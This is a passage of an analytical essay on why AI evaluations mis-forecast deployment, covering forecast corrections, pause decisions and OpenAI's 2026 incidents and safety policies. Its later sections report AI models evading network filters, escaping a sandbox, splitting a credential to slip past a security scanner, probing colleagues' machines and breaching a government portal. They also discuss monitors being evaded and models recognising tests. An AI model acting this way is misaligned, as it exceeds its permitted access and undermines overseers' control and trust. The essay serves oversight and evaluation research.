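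But rankings can stay the same even when an assumption has failed. If the retailer launches two assistants and forgets to let either of them issue refunds, both will do far worse than expected, but the better one will probably still come first. Rankings can also change by chance alone when two systems perform almost equally well.

The most demanding test is whether a correction predicts cases that played no part in fitting it. OpenAI ran such a test on its challenging prompts. For each of the nine kinds of harmful content that they cover, the researchers took three earlier models and fitted a line between the failure rate on these prompts, x, and the rate in real use, q:

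$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

They then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's rates in real use. Seven of the nine forecasts were within a factor of about 2.1 of the real rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 11.4. The three earlier models had failed on 8% to 16% of the challenging prompts in this category, but GPT-5.4 failed on none, so the forecast depended on extending the line far beyond the data. For extremism, the forecast was more than 30 times too low, because the prompts had never produced a failure in any model and so there were no failures to fit the line to.

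Seven out of nine is a weaker result than it sounds, because assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue gave a closer forecast in five of the nine categories. A correction that predicts new cases is evidence of miscalibration only if it is also more accurate than a forecast that ignores the evaluation.

This test can be wrong in both directions. A correction can fail even though the cause of the gap hasn't changed, for instance if the engineers subtract 50 points from a score that they should have multiplied by four ninths. A correction can also pass too easily. If the engineers fit it to a random half of last year's conversations and check it on the other half, both halves come from the same assistant, database and customers, so success is weak evidence that the correction will work for the next version. The fresh cases have to differ from the old ones in the same ways that the next launch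 will.

### Recalibration as a diagnosis

Evaluators normally recalibrate to improve a forecast, but a failed attempt can also be informative. If fixing one known error doesn't improve the final result, something else must be wrong. Kurbucz's *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, a statistics paper from August 2026, turns this idea into a procedure.

It is about how an outcome differs between groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Researchers often have a classifier's probabilities instead, such as a 70% chance that a person belongs to group A. Using these probabilities in place of the missing records requires two main assumptions. The first is calibration, which means about 70% of the people given a 70% probability belong to group A, both overall and within each subgroup the analysis adjusts for. The second is exclusion, which means the probability gives no further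 information about the outcome once group membership and the other recorded facts are known.

Kurbucz's test needs a sample of people whose true group is known. The researcher splits the sample in half, uses one half to correct the probabilities, and repeats the analysis on the other half. This correction can fix poor calibration but may not fix exclusion. If the estimate moves towards a trusted benchmark, poor calibration was probably the main problem. If calibration was already good and the estimate hardly moves, or if the estimate moves sharply away from the benchmark, exclusion is the most likely explanation.

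Kurbucz tried this on a forest data set, where a classifier guesses the type of tree cover and the outcome is the distance to water. The classifier's probabilities were badly calibrated. Up to 32% of the variation in its errors was predictable from the scores and other recorded facts, when none should have been. Recalibration cut this to 0.3% or less on fresh data, but the final estimate got worse.

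The explanation is easiest to follow with only two groups. Let a be the part of the score that the other recorded facts can't predict, and d the direct link between the score and the outcome that exclusion rules out. In large samples, the estimated difference between the groups is off by

$$\frac{E[a\,d]}{E[a^2]}$$

Recalibration made the scores less spread out. In the forest data, the largest component of the denominator fell from 0.122 to 0.029. A smaller denominator makes the error larger unless the numerator shrinks by at least the same proportion. The scores were also directly linked to the distance to water, because the classifier used soil type and wilderness area, which help to predict that distance even when the tree cover is known. Repairing the calibration had therefore probably magnified the effect of the other false assumption.

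On census data about income and race, calibration was already good and recalibration changed nothing, but some estimates were still far from the benchmark estimates based on people's recorded race (−0.47 against −0.07 in one comparison). The classifier used facts such as occupation, which affect income directly, so exclusion was again the likely problem. In a third data set, of 464,700 registered voters in North Carolina, the classifier used only surnames, which had almost no direct link to turnout. There, the estimates for the two largest gaps were close to the benchmark (−0.52 against −0.55 for Hispanic voters, and −0.52 against −0.53 for Asian voters).

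Kurbucz says that these checks can't prove that exclusion holds, and describes the forest result only as consistent with the explanation above. None of the data sets involves a language model or an AI evaluation, but the reasoning still applies because an evaluator also relies on several assumptions and can usually fix one before the others.

Engineers could get a similar result if easy test cases and a strict grader had been cancelling each other out. Once they replaced the grader, their next forecast would be too high, and they might naturally blame the new grader and put the old one back. If they have checked that the new grader agrees with human judgement on fresh conversations, they should keep it and examine the test cases.

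## Responding to each kind of gap

An engineer who mistakes a miscalibration for a failed assumption discards a forecast that could have been corrected, and loses a useful test. If the engineer makes the opposite mistake, they correct a forecast that rests on a false assumption, and their decision to launch the system is based on a guess.

### Correcting the forecast and moving the threshold

In the retailer's four launches, the assistant misled customers about twice as often as forecast, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 conversations became 20, with a 95% interval from 14 to 28. Suppose the retailer won't launch a version that misleads more than 20 customers per 100,000 conversations, and the next version has a forecast of 9. Should the retailer launch it?

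The corrected forecast is 18, which is under the limit, but the interval runs up to 25. To be about 97.5% sure of staying under the limit, the retailer needs the upper end of the interval to be no higher than 20. With T for the limit and the other symbols as before, the highest acceptable uncorrected forecast is

$$\frac{T}{e^{\,m + t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}}} = \frac{20}{2.77} \approx 7.2$$

so this version should wait. The engineers have to choose between correcting the forecast and lowering the threshold. If they correct a forecast of 7 to 14 and then compare it with 7.2, they count the same error twice and reject a version that was good enough.

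The interval covers only the kind of variation seen in the four launches. If the next version will also serve customers in a new country, the engineers may want a wider interval. For example, if they double the spread s, the interval for a forecast of 10 widens to 10–38, and the threshold drops to about 5. No formula gives the right amount of widening, so it helps to write down the reason for it and check later whether it was needed.

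Developers of large models also add margins, though usually without calculating them. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it can do in real use. The company has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. This caution is sensible for severe risks, but a margin with no stated size is hard to check against what happens later.

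The retailer can check its correction on the next launch if it sets the factor and the interval beforehand. However, it never learns the deployed rate of a version it holds back, so its record will contain only low forecasts. Instead of holding back a borderline version, it could release it to 5% of its customers for a week. With a million conversations a week, that gives 50,000 conversations and, at a rate of 20 per 100,000, about ten cases. By chance, the count could be as low as 5 or as high as 16, so the retailer would detect a rate five times too high but not one slightly over the limit.

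### Withdrawing a claim and whatever rests on it

When an assumption has failed, past errors no longer show how wrong the number could be, so the retailer should withdraw the claim instead of attaching a wider margin to it. The assistant may still be as good as they thought, but the test is no longer evidence of that.

Other claims may have relied on the same assumption. Suppose the engineers discover that the seventh version recognises simulated customers by their order numbers and treats them better.

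| Claim about the seventh version | Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| It will resolve 41% of live cases | Simulated customers, minus 50 points | Withdraw |
| It misleads fewer customers than the sixth version | The same simulated customers for both | Withdraw, because the sixth didn't recognise them |
| It doesn't give out strangers' addresses | Simulated customers | Withdraw, and test again first |
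| It knows the refund policy | Written questions with no customer | Check whether it recognises these too |
| It replies within four seconds | Timings from the live product | Keep |

The comparison with the sixth version may be unreliable. A biased test usually still ranks two systems correctly because the bias applies to both, but here it applies to only one.

The engineers can draw up such a list quickly only if somebody recorded what each claim depends on. Other industries do this with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's governance framework contains a smaller version of the idea. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold.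 For the retailer, one such condition would be "the assistant can tell our simulated customers from real ones".

### Restrict, roll back or pause

The assistant is still running after a claim is withdrawn, so the retailer has to decide what it may do while the engineers build a new evaluation. If they know which cases are affected, the retailer can restrict the assistant, for instance by sending complicated requests to human staff until the database works. If the problem arrived with a new version, the retailer can roll back to the old one. OpenAI did this with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and it worked because the previous version had a record in real use. An old version supported only by the same broken test would be no safer. Rolling back also wouldn't fix a slow database, which would delay the old version just as much. If the engineers know neither which cases are affected nor when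 the problem began, a pause may be the only option.

The assumption that a system can be stopped at any time needs its own test. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes an incident on September 20, 2026, in which an OpenAI research model got around network filters during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

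Restrictions can also create new gaps. OpenAI paused frontier training in September and restarted it on October 1 without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Its agents now work in an offline copy of web material during training and most evaluations. This is a reasonable way to protect other people's websites, but many of these models will later work for customers on the live web, where pages change and other people's systems respond. Good behaviour in the offline copy is therefore weaker evidence about deployment than the same behaviour on the live web would be, and OpenAI will need another way to check how the models behave when they move to the live web.

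### Acting before the cause is known

Investigations take time. The engineers who traced the 2026 Claude Code bug needed more than a week, and the product kept running in the meantime. Whether to wait is a question of costs. Let C be the cost of a pause, q the probability that an assumption has failed, and L the loss from carrying on if it has. Pausing is cheaper on average if

$$C < qL$$

Suppose a week's pause would cost the retailer $5,000, a week of leaked addresses would cost $50,000, and the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the assistant is leaking them. The expected loss from a week without a pause, qL, is then $10,000. That is twice the cost of the pause, so the retailer should pause even though the assistant probably isn't leaking addresses. The break-even probability, C/L, is 10%, so the engineers only need to know whether q is above 10%.

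Often they don't know even that much. If q could be anything from 5% to 40% and L anything from 20 to 200, then qL could be anything from 1 to 80, which is too wide a range to settle the question by itself. Some ways of dealing with this uncertainty are still better than others.

Using the most likely loss instead of the average is a mistake. If nine leaks in ten cause a loss of 5 because nobody notices, and one in ten causes a loss of 455 because a stalker gets an address, the average loss is 50. An engineer who uses the typical loss of 5 gets a qL of 1 instead of 10, and proceeds.

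Averaging q and L separately is also a mistake when they are correlated. Suppose one engineer believes that q is 5% and L is 10, a colleague believes that q is 35% and L is 90, and their manager trusts them equally. The correct expected loss is 16, the average of the two products, 0.5 and 31.5. Multiplying the averages (20% and 50) gives only 10. If the pause cost 12, the manager should pause, but the incorrect figure would favour continuing.

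The comparison also leaves out the option of a short pause to look. Suppose a one-day check costs 1, and the retailer pauses for the rest of the week, at a further cost of 4, only if the check finds a problem. If the check misses a share μ of real failures, the expected cost is

$$1 + 0.2\,(1-\mu)\times 4 + 0.2\,\mu \times 50 = 1.8 + 9.2\mu$$

A perfect check reduces the cost to 1.8, compared with 5 for the full pause and 10 for carrying on. But if the check misses more than about a third of failures, the retailer is better off pausing for the week without it. Engineers under pressure to resume may be tempted to use a quick test that misses that many.

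OpenAI followed a similar course on a larger scale in August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs and evaluations. OpenAI also kept many other jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. That order makes sense because safety and alignment work reduces the uncertainty about q.

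Very short pauses need much less justification. At the same rate, an hour's pause costs the retailer about 0.03, so it is worth having even if only one alarm in 1,000 is real, provided an hour is long enough for somebody to check the alarm. This is a reason to make short pauses automatic, so that nobody has to argue for one when an alarm goes off. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, under which developers decide before release which events will count as triggers and who does what when one occurs.

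The people who estimate L may not be the ones who bear it. If four fifths of the harm from a leak falls on customers who never sue, the retailer's own loss is 10, its qL is 2, and carrying on looks cheaper than a pause costing 5. AI developers have the same problem. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and that the company took 84 days to tell the agency. The cost of a pause, however, falls on the developer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause had a competitive cost, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI argues that shared standards would remove the disadvantage for companies that take more precautions. This argument serves OpenAI's interests, but the arithmetic supports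 it, because lowering C favours a pause just as raising L does.

### How OpenAI changed its long-running model

OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox and hid what it was doing from a security scanner. The company's tests had not covered such behaviour. OpenAI paused internal access before it had a full explanation, then made four changes, which it described in July 2026.

It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain its instructions better on long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

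OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is roughly the right sequence for a failed coverage assumption, and few developers have described theirs in such detail. However, the replay is weak evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, and a small set can't rule out a substantial miss rate. If there had been 20 serious attempts and the monitor had caught all of them, the true share of misses could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, partly by chance and partly because the reconstruction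 is imperfect. If the monitor flags nothing in a replay, there may have been nothing to catch, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor works.

The low-severity examples are debatable too. In one, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. Both cases caused little harm, but the first did so only by luck. The attempt matters more than the outcome when forecasting what the next model will do.

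### Symptoms and causes

The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing its account, but argued that the company had treated only the symptoms. He thinks releasing models step by step works if developers use each incident to find the underlying problem, but becomes dangerous if they only "patch the marginal issue over and over". He doubts that poor memory was the real cause, because the model had written that it was splitting up a credential to get past the scanner, and a model that had forgotten the restriction wouldn't do that.

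That objection is strong for the scanner incident. It is less clear for the contest submission, where the model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results and followed the wrong one. Still, forgetting can't easily explain why the model spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI gives memory as one example of what it changed, so its other training may have addressed more than that.

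The two sides partly disagree about which number to reduce. If a model attempts a harmful actions per 1,000 sessions and the monitor catches a share k of them, the number that get through is

$$a\,(1-k)$$

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts (a) and the monitor catches 50% of them (k), so five get through. A better monitor that catches 90% reduces this to one. Training the model to make only two attempts also reduces it to one, even with the old monitor. Both give the same result until a more capable successor learns to evade the better monitor and k falls back to 50%. The developer that relied on the better monitor then lets five attempts through again, while the developer that reduced the attempts still lets through only one, if its training carries over to the successor.

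OpenAI reported how well its safeguards caught misbehaviour but not how often the retrained model attempted it. The rate of attempts would do most to settle the argument. Thezvi accepts monitoring as one layer of defence around a model that would plausibly behave well without it, but rejects it as the long-term answer for a model that keeps trying to escape.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards this position. Guidelines it published in September call for experiments after serious incidents to find out how training produced the behaviour, for example by removing parts of the training and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

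### Training to the new tests

Evaluations built from incidents are attractive because the behaviour they test has actually occurred. But once a developer trains a model to pass them, a pass may show only that the model has learned to respect those particular restrictions in those settings, rather than restrictions in general. Thezvi raises a worse possibility, that penalising visible misbehaviour teaches a model to hide it.

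Suppose the retailer collects 50 conversations in which its assistant leaked an address, or nearly did, and builds a test from each. The assistant fails 40% of them. The engineers train it on half of the tests, and afterwards it fails 2% of runs on that half and 25% of runs on the other half. The 25% is the more useful result because it shows that the assistant did improve, but by much less than the engineers would have concluded from the 2%.

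Even the 25% may be too low. If eight of the incidents involved a husband asking about his wife's parcel, a random split will put some in each half, so the model will be tested on a kind of incident it has already seen. The engineers should hold back whole kinds of incident, such as every case involving a forwarded email. The results will look worse, but they will better indicate what will happen with the next kind of leak.

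OpenAI reports that better results on its incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in deployment. Comparing evaluation results with later behaviour is the right approach, and the finding is evidence against the idea that the model had merely learned the tests. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI gave figures and said whether the later deployment included new kinds of obstacle.

Two measures in the September guidelines are relevant to the danger. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. This protects monitoring that relies on the reasoning. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block further progress.

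The second measure could backfire. The easiest thing to track is how often a model mentions being tested, and a team that has to keep that rate below a limit may unintentionally select models that notice tests just as often but mention them less. A limit on how well a model can recognise tests when asked directly would be harder to game this way, though GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 would probably have exceeded it.

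### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Developers could avoid some of these repairs by checking assumptions before launch. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, from May 2026, proposes two tools for this.

A BenchmarkCard is a form with two halves. A benchmark's developers fill in the first half once, with facts about how they made it. Anyone who wants to rely on the benchmark then fills in the second half for their own deployment. The paper's example uses the medical test from the trial in which accuracy fell from 95% to 34%.

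| Question | Benchmark designers' answer | Does it hold in deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Three doctors, and four others reviewed them | No, patients write their own questions |
| Do the examples contain all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave things out |
| Is it one message or a conversation? | One message | No |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, users decide |
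| What does the score measure? | How often the model picks the right condition or treatment | No, the real outcome depends on what users do |

Someone who had filled this in before the trial could not have predicted 34%, but would have had little reason to expect 95%.

Staged evaluation then works through the doubtful answers, cheapest first.

1. Run the benchmark and compare its card with the planned deployment.
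2. Collect data on the assumptions about the conversation, such as a sample of questions that patients wrote.
3. Measure how much performance falls when each of these assumptions is dropped, and improve the model until the loss is small enough.
4. Rank the assumptions about what people do afterwards, by how much they could matter and how little is known about them.
5. Run studies with real people on the most important ones.

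When an assumption fails, developers can sometimes change the deployment instead of the test. The paper suggests reminders that get patients to follow the model's advice. This would make the benchmark a better predictor of results in deployment, but it wouldn't necessarily improve care. The models in the trial chose the right course of action only 56% of the time even when given the full scenario, so patients who always followed their advice would still have been wrong in 44% of cases.

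The researchers answer the objection that all this takes too many resources by arguing that the early steps need only a few samples from the deployment, and that the later ones can concentrate on whatever could cause a large gap. They also propose a public database of trials and tested assumptions, so that one hospital can use what another has learned. This would help only to a degree, because evidence that patients in one country follow a chatbot's advice may not hold in another.

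The researchers acknowledge that the cards are "proposed but not validated", and nobody yet knows whether they change what hospitals do. The example card has no question about whether the tested system is the deployed one, or whether the model can recognise the test. Two more rows would fix that, but a card still can't cover assumptions that nobody has thought of. The final step is also too optimistic. The researchers say that performance in the test and in deployment should be about equal by then, so practitioners can safely deploy. But performance can be equally poor in both, and equal scores don't rule out harms that neither measurement covered.

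### Duties to reassess a model

Some developers have also committed to revisiting their conclusions when new evidence arrives. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act, and OpenAI's governance framework describes how the company applies the Code. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting a model's risks, it will reassess those risks and update its report on the model as appropriate. The framework's examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that make it riskier, and serious incidents.

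OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's rules. The exception for unchanged capabilities is poorly suited to cases where an assumption behind the evaluation fails. For example, a developer may discover that a model recognised its safety tests, which undermines the evidence even though the model hasn't changed. The duty to respond to undermined evidence should cover this, but it depends on someone inside the company noticing the problem and deciding that the grounds are reasonable.

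These duties are also narrow. They concern severe risks, including a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A coding agent that became forgetful for two weeks would fall far below that threshold. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from models that get around oversight. The commitment is to reassess and report, not to pause.

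Other companies have their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers typically plan evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and that they may revise their policies as their understanding improves. These revisions can be large; in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

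OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further than the governance framework by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally good enough to count as a safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

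According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security weakness, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

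In these documents, the rule about affected runs comes closest to withdrawing a claim and everything that depends on it. It also requires action when a problem "might" invalidate the case, before anyone has found the cause. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and leave out both internal and public deployment. The long-running model did part of its damage in internal deployment, while OpenAI's staff were using it.

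OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly addresses that problem. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards.

A veto only helps if the people who hold it are willing to use it, and they all work for the company that pays for the delay. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October. Thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's argument that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that fixing this means looking beyond specific rules or new laws to culture. Thezvi adds that determined people can game any rule, and that there is no hope without a strong safety culture. The same could be said of aviation,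 which has that culture as well as rules and regulators who can ground an aircraft. OpenAI's proposal for shared industry standards, which InfoCom covered in December, would require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but it leaves open who would enforce this.
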